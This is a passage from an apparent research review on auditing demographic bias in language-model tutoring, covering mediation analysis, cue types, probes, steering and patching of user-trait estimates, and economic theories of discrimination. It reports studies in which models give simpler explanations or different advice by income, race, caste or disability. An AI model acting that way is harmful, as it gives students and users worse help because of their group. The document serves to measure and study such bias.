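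Suppose a student's group affects the explanation only through the model's estimate of ability. Without a score in the prompt, the model rates the two groups 2 points apart. Each point changes the explanation by one grade, so the explanations are 2 grades apart. When the prompt gives the same score for both groups, the model's new estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 on the score and 0.3 on its original estimate. The ratings are then 0.6 points apart and the explanations 0.6 grades apart. An auditor who assumed that the stated score had replaced the model's estimate would report a direct effect of 0.6 grades, although the true direct effect is zero.

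One check is to ask the model to rate the students again after it sees the score. If the ratings still differ between the groups, the score hasn't equalised inferred ability. These ratings can also be distorted, so a second check is to strengthen the evidence from one mark to ten marks, and then to a record of similar problems the student has solved. If the gap in explanations keeps shrinking, inferred ability probably caused some of the gap that remained after one mark. If the gap stops shrinking at 0.6 however much evidence the model has, the remainder is more likely to come from direct group treatment.

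The score might also change the explanation in ways unrelated to the student's ability. Mentioning a test could lead the model to write in the style of an exam guide, or the extra sentence could draw attention away from the group cue. The auditor can test for the second problem by adding an irrelevant number of the same length, such as a library card number, in place of the score. If that also reduces the gap, the score's effect is partly due to the extra text.

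Stating the user's occupation, as Fuentes and Mueller did, usually gives less precise evidence of ability than a test score.

### The test within one elite college

Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the stated-ability design. They gave GPT-4o-mini only profiles of students at the Indian Institutes of Technology and varied their other attributes. Able-bodied students received explanations at grade level 11.38 and disabled students at 10.70, a gap of 0.68. In the main study, low- or middle-income students from disadvantaged castes at these institutes received explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers.

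Gupta and colleagues conclude that attending a prestigious college doesn't remove the disadvantage. Explanations do remain unequal when the prompt names an elite college, but these gaps don't prove direct group treatment. A place at an elite college indicates that a student is able, but not how able compared with others there. India also reserves places at public engineering colleges for disadvantaged castes and disabled students, so a model may assume that some of these students entered with lower exam scores. Attending the same college would then be weaker evidence of ability for a disabled student than for an able-bodied one.

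The American results suggest that GPT-4o-mini and the other models may not give college enough weight to settle the question. Low-income rural students at Ivy League universities received simpler explanations than high-income urban students at community colleges, with gaps of up to 1.04 grades among Hispanic and Black students. The models might be treating income and location as better evidence of ability than college, or responding to income and location directly.

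The experiment also can't provide an eliminated effect, because that would require comparing profiles that name the college with otherwise identical profiles that don't. In the wider experiment with GPT-4o-mini, where the profiles named various colleges, disability alone lowered the grade by 0.63. The gap at elite institutes was 0.68, so it appears to be about the same there. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would disappear if the model had better evidence of ability.

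A stronger version would state each student's entrance exam rank, or marks on recent physics problems, as well as the college. If the gap of 0.68 grades remained, the direct route would be a more likely cause. For example, the model might be following the advice to write plainly for disabled readers.

### What else a group cue changes

A model that is told a student's physics score can still infer everything else about the student. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the same problem in experiments on people. To test whether the public is less willing to attack democracies, researchers may tell some people that a country is a democracy and others that it is not. But the first group is more likely to imagine a country in Europe, so the difference between the two groups' answers may be due to geography. Dafoe and colleagues found that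 researchers showed any awareness of this problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

They predict that a description will shift beliefs about whatever goes with it in the real world. In an audit, "low-income" could lead a model to infer weaker English, a worse school, less access to private tutoring and parents who didn't go to college. Each of these inferences may affect the text, even among students with the same physics score. The effect of the cue as written includes them, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a poor student described as having excellent English and a good school.

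Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask people about background features that the description shouldn't change. An auditor could ask the model to guess the English level and age of students who differ only in stated income. If the guesses for a trait differ, the comparison hasn't held that trait constant.

They also tested three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details held constant what people assumed about those details and others closely correlated with them, but their other assumptions could still vary. By this logic, stating a physics score might also settle what a model assumes about a student's maths, but probably not their English.

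The third approach was to write a chance event into the scenario, so that the attribute of interest would reveal little about the background. For language of schooling, the prompt could include a lottery that assigned the student to a Hindi-medium or an English-medium school. The model would then have less reason to infer family income or caste from the school. It could still infer weaker English, which might result from the schooling itself. Dafoe and colleagues found that this approach tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs, but it has problems of its own. For example, an unusual story about a lottery might affect the explanation.

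### Names, dialect and explicit labels

An audit's results can also depend on how the prompt signals the group. Gupta and colleagues state every attribute outright, but real students may reveal their background only through a name, a way of writing or earlier messages. Several 2026 studies compared such cues and found that they often lead to different conclusions.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of cue on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The tasks included medical, legal and salary advice, judging disputes posted on Reddit, and writing about political issues. For each kind of cue, they made 24 comparisons, looking for differences by gender, race and age in each task. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24 comparisons,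 real conversation histories in 9, and names in the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) in only 1.

How race was signalled could also change the direction of the gap. Scores were often lower for White users than for Black users when conversation histories signalled race, but this pattern reversed with explicit labels in the Reddit and political writing tasks. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) likewise found that stating an identity and writing in a dialect associated with it could move response quality in opposite directions.

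*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names, dialect, conversation histories and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave statistically significant racial differences in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender. With so many prompts, even very small differences can be significant, so some of these reversals may matter little in practice. But in 32 percent of cases, an audit with only one kind of cue would have given a different direction for the racial difference than the majority of cues did.

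This is partly because models do not recognise every cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, the models identified Black users from explicit labels over 99 percent of the time. They identified them from African American English in only 14.5 and 9.7 percent of cases, respectively, and from conversation histories in less than 2 percent.

Tonneau and colleagues then used these answers much as an auditor would use ability ratings. They regressed the models' advice on the race the models inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal and the prompt's reading level. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations, and in those seven its effect was larger than that of the intended race. This suggests that much of a cue's effect depends on what the model infers from it. But inferred race was not randomly assigned, so other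 features of the prompt may have affected both the inference and the advice.

OLMo 2 shows that a cue can also change a model's answers without the model inferring the user's race. It never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its advice changed more with dialect than any other model's. For example, it could give favourable answers to legal questions at different rates for different dialects because it responds to the grammar or vocabulary itself. Similarly, asking a tutor model to rate a student's ability might not reveal its response to the way the student writes.

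Dialect also lowered the reading level of the prompt, while conversation histories raised it. A tutor that matched the student's style would write more simply for someone who used shorter words, whatever it inferred about ability. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because their prompts differ only in the profile, but they use explicit labels, the kind of cue that produced the most differences in Weeber and colleagues' study. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit statement as a request to personalise the answer, and warn that experiments with such cues may overestimate the effects in ordinary use.

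How much of the gap comes from each route could therefore depend on the cue, even if the total gap does not. A stated low income might mainly lower the model's estimate of the student's ability, while the student's spelling and grammar might mainly change the style of the reply. An auditor could run the test-score experiment separately with explicit labels, names and students' own writing, and report the remaining gap for each. Most of the evidence on cue types comes from yes-or-no answers and salary figures, so it is not yet clear how much the gap in explanations would vary.

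## Experiments inside the model: reading and changing the ability estimate

Editing a prompt to change what the model assumes about a student's ability may also change something else. With an open-weight model, researchers can instead inspect and alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Two of the four models that Gupta and colleagues audited, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, are open-weight. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, run on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders can't see their internals.

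### Activations, probes, steering and patching

A language model splits its input into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called *activations*, that the next layers use. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. A researcher can treat this list as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space and look for a direction in which the point moves when, for example, the user seems more educated.

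A *linear probe* finds such a direction from labelled examples by fitting the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

To find out, the researcher has to change the activations. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to them while the model runs, at a strength the researcher sets. *Patching* runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from one run into the other, so the inserted values are ones the model itself produced.

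Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the internals of language models in 2020. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* describes their aim as identifying the components responsible for gender bias. Their mediators were parts of the network, such as single neurons. An audit of explanations needs to use the model's estimate of the student's ability as the mediator, and many neurons may contribute to that estimate.

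*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows chatbot users what the model assumes about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers trained probes on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat played users who differed in these attributes. The best probe for each attribute was right on 94 to 98 percent of the conversations held back from training.

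They then steered LLaMa2Chat towards contrasting users, such as rich and poor ones, on 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right users for 80 to 93 percent of the questions. Another set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's message, did better at steering (93 to 100 percent) but slightly worse at reading the attributes, so the best direction for reading an estimate is not always the best one for changing it.

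Steering can also change the facts in an answer. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights. A tutor model could leave out a harder method if its estimate of the student's ability is low, and the explanation's grade level might barely change.

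### Copying the estimate from one run into another

Suppose that a researcher has found the part of the activations that holds the ability estimate. Call that part A and the rest of the model's computation R, with 1 for the privileged cue and 2 for the marginalised one. The ideal experiment then has three runs, shown here with the average grade levels of the worked example:

1. Give the model a profile with the privileged cue. The explanation is at grade 11.
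2. Give it the same profile with the marginalised cue, and save A₂. The explanation is at grade 9.
3. Give it the privileged version again, but replace A₁ with A₂ while the model runs. The explanation is at grade 9.5.

The third run gives the model the privileged cue and the ability estimate that belongs to the marginalised one. If g turns A and R into a grade level, the definitions in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* become:

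indirect effect = g(A₁, R₁) − g(A₂, R₁) = 11 − 9.5 = 1.5

direct effect = g(A₂, R₁) − g(A₂, R₂) = 9.5 − 9 = 0.5

Copying A₁ into the marginalised run gives the other pair of natural effects, 1.2 and 0.8.

In the simplest case, the ability estimate lies along a single direction u, which has length 1. The model's estimate for a prompt is then the score s = h · u, where h stands for the activations. The researcher replaces the privileged run's activations h₁ with:

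h₁ + (s₂ − s₁)u

The edited activations have the marginalised run's ability score and are otherwise unchanged. The researcher has to edit the activations at every token that carries the estimate and keep editing while the model writes. If not, the model could work out its original estimate again from the group cue, which is still in the prompt.

Wage studies can't observe an outcome like the one in the third run, so economists have to predict it from other people's wages. Here the model writes the text, so the researcher doesn't need regression lines or overlapping ratings. Inferred English, which complicated the regressions, is part of R₁ and keeps its privileged value without anyone having to measure it.

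The researcher can also use this tool to measure the controlled direct effect, by setting the ability score to the same value in both runs and comparing the explanations. The model could give an exam mark in the prompt less weight for some groups of students, but it can't do this with a score the researcher sets directly.

In exchange, the researcher has to assume that the edit changes all of the ability estimate and nothing else. The example with inferred English shows what happens when this fails. There, the marginalised cue lowered the explanation by 0.5 grades through inferred ability and by 1.0 through inferred English:

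| Share of the ability difference copied | Share of the English difference copied | Measured effect, in grades | Apparent share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 60% | 0% | 0.3 | 20% |
| 100% | 40% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.7 | 47% |

An edit that only partly changes the model's ability estimate understates how much of the effect passes through inferred ability, and here an edit that also changes the model's estimate of the student's English overstates it. The measured effect alone doesn't reveal either error. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* notes that researchers have not yet developed fully rigorous methods for intervening on mediators of this kind.

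### The expertise direction

Fuentes and Mueller tested both steps of a similar route in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, though without copying estimates between runs. They wrote one set of sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another typical of a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Their expertise direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. A prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last token's activations onto that direction.

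GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common American occupations, divided equally among four career stages from apprentice to veteran. The models answered each question five times, which gave 10,000 replies per model for each group of users. Reading level was the average of the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Dale-Chall score, which counts words that aren't on a list of words American fourth-graders know. To check this measure, Fuentes and Mueller scored news articles rewritten for learners of English at three levels. The average scores rose with the level of the articles, from 8.8 to 10.0 to 10.7. The models' replies stopped after 100 tokens, so the scores measure only the openings.

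Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of answers from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and steering away from it lowered the level. The size of the effect varied by occupation. In one example, a developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposal to change shared code). Without steering, Llama recommended a small, well-documented contribution. When steered towards novice, it first explained what a pull request is, much as Qwen defined a capacitor for the rural student.

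The evidence is less convincing in another example, where a developer asks Gemma 2 2B how to read other people's code. Even with steering towards expertise, the reply still recommends first getting a solid grasp of data structures, algorithms and control flow. The direction may therefore affect a reply's style more than how much knowledge it assumes.

The shifts were also very large. Fuentes and Mueller added or subtracted five times the average difference between expert and novice sentences, and subtracted ten times that difference in Gemma 2 9B. A mention of income or race probably moves the score much less. The steering experiment shows that shifts along this direction can change reading level, but not how much a shift of ordinary size changes it.

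To test the other step, how the user's description affects the expertise score, they added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each question. Relevant facts changed the score in the expected direction. For nearly all occupations, users whose occupation was related to the question scored higher than users from another field. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who never attended college, except in Gemma 2 2B.

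The score also varied with race and gender. Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black and Hispanic users, especially women, and much lower ones to White men. Reading level mostly did not match these scores. It showed no significant gap by gender and only a small one by race, which favoured Asian users even though Gemma 2 2B had rated them as less expert than White and Black users.

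Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the biases in a model's representations. Their evidence is uneven, because they report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to their main results. If the score does differ between groups but the text doesn't, the differences may be too small to change the wording, a direct effect may cancel them out, or the score may partly measure something other than expertise.

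### Income and the opposite signs

Income was the exception, with a visible gap in reading level. In the instruction-tuned models, the versions trained to follow requests, high-income users got more complex replies in most occupations, which agrees with the student audits. But Gemma 2 9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, so in that model income seems to move the expertise score and the complexity of the text in opposite directions. An appendix reports "lower expertise scores" for low-income users after instruction tuning, but the phrase probably refers to reading level, which is the topic of that passage.

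When the direct effect and the effect through the ability estimate have opposite signs, it is meaningless to say what share of a gap goes through the estimate. Suppose the low-income cue raises the expertise score by one point, each point adds 0.5 grades, and low-income users still get text 0.5 grades simpler than high-income users. Then −0.5 grades of the gap come through expertise and 1.0 is direct, or −100 percent and 200 percent of it. The effects in grades are still informative, since they mean the model would simplify even more for low-income users if it didn't rate them as more expert.

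If the expertise score is a good measure, inferred ability can't explain why Gemma 2 9B writes more simply for low-income users. Fuentes and Mueller's comparison with the base models also counts against this explanation. They found that the income gap in reading level appears only after instruction tuning, while the order of the groups' expertise scores changes little. If tuning had only made the models adapt more strongly to expertise, low-income users of Gemma 2 9B should have received more complex replies. Tuning may instead have taught the model to write plainly for people who say they are poor, regardless of what they know.

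Stating the user's occupation usually raised the expertise scores in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and brought the groups' scores closer together. In Gemma 2 9B it often did the opposite, although the gaps in reading level generally narrowed across the models. Better evidence of expertise can't explain the cases where reading levels became more equal but expertise scores became less equal. In those cases, the model may simply have given less weight to the user's income once the occupation was stated.

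### Expertise is not ability

The expertise direction contrasts years of study with having just begun, so it measures what a person has already learned. This differs slightly from inferred ability, which is about what a student can understand. For example, a strong student in the first week of a circuits course is a novice with high ability. The difference matters because tutors mostly deal with students who are still learning the material, since students rarely ask for explanations of things they have mastered.

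Expertise and ability may also call for different text. A tutor might define a capacitor for any beginner, then move quickly if the beginner is able. A model that did this would show a large effect of expertise on the first paragraph and a large effect of ability on the rest. Short replies like those in Fuentes and Mueller would mainly capture the effect of expertise.

Their hiring experiment suggests that the direction isn't specific to expertise either. They asked the models whether to hire applicants for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Steering away from expertise lowered the hiring rate in all three models, and steering towards it raised the rate in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but not in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3 8B's hiring rate was 95 percent without steering, 99 percent when steered towards expertise and 41 percent when steered away from it. But steering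 Llama towards "collaboration" or "adaptability" raised the rate to 100 percent, and most of the job-related directions they built were similar to one another, so all of them may contain a general impression of a good worker.

Llama also tended to give rejected applicants slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones, even though artificially raising the score made it hire more people. Steering can thus change a model's decisions through a score that has little to do with how it ordinarily makes them. Neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender, so this experiment adds no evidence of a hidden demographic bias.

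For tutoring, a researcher could build a direction from sentences about ability, such as "I usually follow this kind of problem the first time" and "I usually get lost in this kind of problem". The model's activation along this direction should change in response to a physics mark in the prompt, but not when the student only mentions being new to the topic.

### Why the two steps can't be multiplied

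It is tempting to combine the two steps by multiplication. If a cue lowers expertise by half a point on average, and each point is worth one grade on average, the effect through expertise would seem to be half a grade. This can be wrong even if both averages are exactly right:

| Questions | Effect of the cue on expertise | Grades per point of expertise | Effect through expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
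| First half | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The product of the averages is −0.5 grades, but the cue doesn't change any text through the estimate of expertise. The cue lowers the estimate only in the first half of the questions, and the estimate affects the wording only in the second half.

In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two effects. Here that is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Using the product of the averages can also understate an effect. If the cue lowered expertise by 1 only on the questions where each point is worth 2 grades, the true average would be −1, but the product of the averages would still be −0.5.

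This matters in practice because Fuentes and Mueller found that both effects vary by occupation. A model might rate low-income users lower mainly on software questions, where technical terms leave little room for simpler wording, but adapt its wording mainly on retail questions. Multiplying the two effects within each occupation and then averaging would remove part of the error, and doing so for each question would remove more. But the steering effect also comes from a push five times the size of the expert-novice difference, and a small shift may have a different effect per point. Copying the estimate between two versions of the same prompt avoids the multiplication.

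The explained component of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is also a product, the slope times the difference in mean ratings. An auditor who pools easy and hard problems could make the same mistake, so auditors should at least run the decomposition separately for each type.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A probe's accuracy doesn't show where to intervene. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows this for Mistral 7B in a task where the model predicts how demographic groups answer opinion surveys. In one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, the distances between the groups' representations resembled the real differences between their survey answers. Predictions from a probe on that head's 128 numbers were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions.

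The model made little use of this information. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2 percent of their average error. Copying the head's activations from one group's prompt into another's never moved the answers significantly towards the second prompt's correct answers. For groups defined by race and religion, it moved them away from those answers. The clearest effect came from copying the activations of all 32 heads in that layer for groups defined by race and political ideology, which recovered 42 percent of the effect of changing the identity in the prompt. Robbani found these groups to be among the less faithfully represented.

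An auditor who patches an ability estimate and sees no change in the explanation can't conclude that the whole gap is direct, because the model may store another copy of the estimate in a different layer, as Robbani acknowledges for the survey task. The auditor can test the patch by copying the estimate from a prompt that calls the student an expert into one that calls the student a beginner. Weissburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o writes more complex text for experts, and a researcher could look for the same difference in an open model. If the copied estimate reproduces only 40 percent of that difference, the patch probably misses much of the estimate.

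Activations can also track a model's behaviour even when it is unclear what they represent. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared film recommendations after conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. They used patching to find the layers that affected the recommendations in five models, including Llama 3 8B and Phi-4. In those layers, larger changes in activations predicted larger changes in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

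That change includes everything the hint altered. A model might recommend films about Black history because it has inferred the user's race, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues avoid claiming that the models infer an identity first. Similarly, the full difference between a model's activations for a rural student and for an urban one would combine the effects of inferred ability and direct group treatment, so copying all of it would only reproduce the total gap.

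### Whether an edit can change only one thing

A model's estimates of different user traits may overlap. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for neurons associated with race and ethnicity in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the neurons they found also responded to geography, language or culture. Reversing the neurons' activity changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. They searched only the last four layers, so some of the remaining effects may have come from earlier ones. A clean separation seems especially unlikely for a cue such as Hindi-medium schooling, which concerns both language and social background.

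Yan and colleagues tested whether removing the direction for one attribute would leave another unaffected, using conversations that hinted at both. Recommendations associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and the other attribute's recommendations stayed the same in only 3 of those 7. The best result was in Mistral 7B, where removing the gender direction reduced gender-related recommendations by 17 percentage points and changed race-related ones by less than one. In Qwen3 8B, by contrast, race-related recommendations fell by 13 points and age-related ones by 10.

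In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to read and change a model's estimates of its user. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as income, education and complexity of reasoning. They compressed the conversation's activations into 128 numbers and fed these to a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the copy gave the same answers. The 128 numbers therefore encode the model's answers about the user, and a researcher can change them and write them back.

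In Llama 3.1 8B, writing in a new value flipped the model's answer about the targeted attribute in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random push of the same size. The method worked less often in Qwen3 8B (51 percent) and OLMo 3 7B (44 percent). These figures are somewhat high because Holmov and colleagues report results at the steering strength that worked best for each change.

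The edits in Llama also flipped 37 percent of the answers about attributes that they were not meant to change. Some of these flips may not be errors. A model edited to represent the user as poor may also infer less education, as it would if the user had mentioned being poor. Side effects don't matter if they follow from the changed ability estimate, because they are then part of the ability route. For example, a lower estimate might lead the model to infer that the student is bored by physics and add cheerful examples. But an edit that lowers inferred English only because the two estimates share some of the 128 numbers has changed something outside that route.

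How well a probe works on real conversations depends on the text used to train it. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that explicitly stated an attribute, for example "I don't have much money" followed by an everyday request. On similar prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On real conversations, where the task was to predict the model's own answer about the user, they scored 0.43, not far above the chance level of 0.34. Probes trained on the real conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

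This problem may also affect the expertise direction, which also comes from explicit statements. It may track the expertise that users claim and miss the expertise that a model infers from hints, and in the student audits the whole ability estimate is inferred. The direction does respond to a relevant occupation, so it isn't limited to outright claims, but a direction built from real tutoring conversations would be safer.

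The flipped answers were all to questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues also give a few examples of changed behaviour, such as cheaper travel suggestions after an edit from middle to low income, but they don't measure how much explanations change. An edit could change what the model reports about a student without changing how it teaches them.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence on side effects in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They steered gender or race inside models that made simulated decisions about credit, court cases, university admissions and medical questions. They first removed whatever the prompt contributed along the chosen direction, so every case started from the same neutral point. An auditor could use the same technique to give all students the same ability score.

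In the credit task, stating the applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1 8B's predicted risk by 0.7 percentage points, whereas steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men rated as riskier. When prompts used only the most strongly gendered first names, the difference reached 4.3 points. Cyberey and colleagues take this to suggest that steering detects real risks that a standard prompt audit misses.

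They also checked whether steering gender affected the rest of the decision. They calculated the share of the variation in predicted risk that each main financial variable, such as credit history, accounted for. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding a name. By this measure, an internal edit can affect the rest of the decision less than a change to the prompt does.

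However, the test can't detect a side effect that is the same for everyone. If steering towards "female" also lowered the income that the model assumed for every applicant, all the predictions would shift together and the share due to credit history would stay the same. An edit to students' ability scores that also lowered the model's estimate of their English by the same amount for every student would also pass the test.

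The results also depend on the texts used to define the direction. In Saul 7B, a legal model, sensitivity to race in conviction decisions was 19.7 points when the direction came from dialect data and 4.6 points when it came from texts by writers of different racial identities. The two directions came from different layers, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor who splits a gap in explanations should therefore repeat the split with several independently built ability directions.

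After each edit, the auditor could ask the model to rate the student's physics and English and estimate their age. The physics rating should match its value in the other run, and the other two answers should stay the same unless the model normally infers them from ability. If the English rating changes too, the auditor can remove the English direction from the edit and try again, though this may also remove part of the ability estimate if the two directions overlap.

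## What an "explained" gap says about discrimination

Suppose that reliable ratings, or a clean edit to a model's internals, show that 1.5 grades of a 2.0-grade gap come through inferred ability. It would still be wrong to conclude that most of the gap was not caused by the chatbot, although a wage economist who could explain three quarters of a pay gap might conclude that most of it was not caused by the employer.

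### The model produces its own mediator

Suppose women in some occupation earn less because they have less schooling. Most workers finish school before an employer meets them, so people often read this explained component as the part of the gap that isn't due to the employer. Critics reply that differences in schooling may also reflect discrimination. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports a related criticism from the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, who argue that economists overlook discrimination that results from an organisation's rules and needs no personal prejudice. Even measured performance can reflect earlier discrimination. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, give the example of minority baseball pitchers, who expect biased umpires and change how they pitch, which worsens their statistics.

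In an audit, the model itself produces the difference in the mediator, here its ability ratings. If two versions of a profile differ only in the group cue, the cue causes the 1.5-point difference in ratings, which then lowers the text by 1.5 grades. The whole gap of 2.0 grades is an effect of the cue, and the decomposition only shows how much of that effect passes through the ratings. The explained component has its usual meaning only for characteristics that the model doesn't produce, such as real exam marks that differ between groups.

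Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain two terms from American employment law. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a trait such as gender, and disparate impact means that one group ends up with worse outcomes, whatever the basis. If an employer sets pay by schooling alone, a wage gap explained by schooling is disparate impact. Employment law doesn't govern tutoring, but by these definitions the gap in an audit is disparate treatment, because otherwise identical students get different texts on account of their group. This is true whether the model infers ability from the group or responds to the group directly.

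### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists usually distinguish two sources of discrimination. In *taste-based discrimination*, which Gary Becker described in 1957, employers dislike hiring members of a group even though those workers are as productive as others. Kenneth Arrow objected that unprejudiced firms would make more money and should eventually drive prejudiced ones out of the market. In *statistical discrimination*, employers care only about productivity but can't observe it, so they use group membership to predict it.

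The statistical theory has several versions. Edmund Phelps (1972) considered groups that really differ in average productivity. Arrow (1973) showed how employers' belief that a group is unskilled can become true, because it gives members of that group less reason to acquire skills. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) considered tests that measure ability more reliably for one group than for another.

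The last version matters for tutoring because it can arise even when the groups have the same average ability. Suppose a model starts from an ability estimate of 6 for both English-medium and Hindi-medium students, but gives more weight to the marks of English-medium students. For them, the mark has a weight of 0.8 and the initial estimate 0.2. For Hindi-medium students, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. With a mark of 9, the English-medium student gets a rating of 8.4 and the Hindi-medium student 7.2. With a mark of 3, the ratings are 3.6 and 4.8. The average ratings can be equal, so an audit that compared only averages might find no difference.

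If the model writes an advanced explanation only for students rated 8 or higher, an English-medium student needs a mark of 8.5. A Hindi-medium student can't qualify, because even a perfect 10 gives a rating of only 7.6. *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for wages. When two groups are equally skilled but one group's observable traits reveal less about skill, no firm pays that group more on average, and some firms pay it less.

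The ability route is statistical discrimination, because the model uses the student's group to predict a trait it can't observe. The direct route includes both taste-based discrimination and statistical discrimination on traits that the physics rating doesn't cover. For example, a model might shorten its sentences because it predicts from the student's group that their English is weak.

### How far "taste" can apply to a model

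In Becker's account, employers discriminate because of how they feel about the people they hire. An audit doesn't show that a language model has such feelings, and the market pressure Arrow described doesn't act on it. Bohren and colleagues define a preference against a group without referring to feelings. In their definition, an employer hires anyone whose expected productivity exceeds a threshold, and has a preference against a group if it sets a higher threshold for that group. By this definition, a model could have a "taste" against rural students if it required a higher inferred ability from them than from other students before giving the advanced explanation.

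Such a taste does not necessarily carry over from one model to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or one favouring Black-sounding names.

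Training after the initial stage seems to account for much of this behaviour. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and human preferences. This training increased the models' preference for female and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the instruction-trained models, women were 13 percent more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and disabled candidates were 6 percent less likely to be selected than others. These effects could come from different thresholds, different beliefs about ability, or both.

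Some of the effect through the direct route may come from the prompt rather than the model. The audits' prompt tells the model to suit the explanation to the student's background, which is the kind of rule Small and Pager describe. A model can follow it by using village examples for a rural student, without rating the student poorly or applying a higher threshold.

### How wrong beliefs pass for taste

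Imagine two tutor models that give advanced explanations to students with high enough marks. Both treat the ability they expect from a group as if it were one extra mark, and average it with the marks in the prompt. For privileged students, both expect a 6 and require an average of 7. For marginalised students, one tutor expects only a 5, and the other expects a 6 but requires an average of 7.5. The table shows what the student's marks must average to earn the advanced text:

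| Marks in the prompt | Privileged student, either tutor | Marginalised student, tutor with lower expectation | Marginalised student, tutor with higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.5 | 7.88 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.65 |

With one mark, the two tutors behave identically. Bohren and colleagues prove that any level of discrimination is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and preferences, so behaviour alone can't reveal the source. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) finds that a model's scores vary with an applicant's perceived gender, ethnicity and education, and takes this to suggest that the model infers competence from these attributes, but different thresholds could produce the same scores.

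More evidence separates the two causes, as in the earlier test with ten marks, because only the higher threshold leaves a lasting disadvantage. Bohren and colleagues add the condition that the extra evidence must be of the same kind. If an auditor adds a teacher's letter to the marks, the model may give letters more weight for one group than for the other. Physics marks can't correct a belief about the student's English, so that belief would look like a higher threshold.

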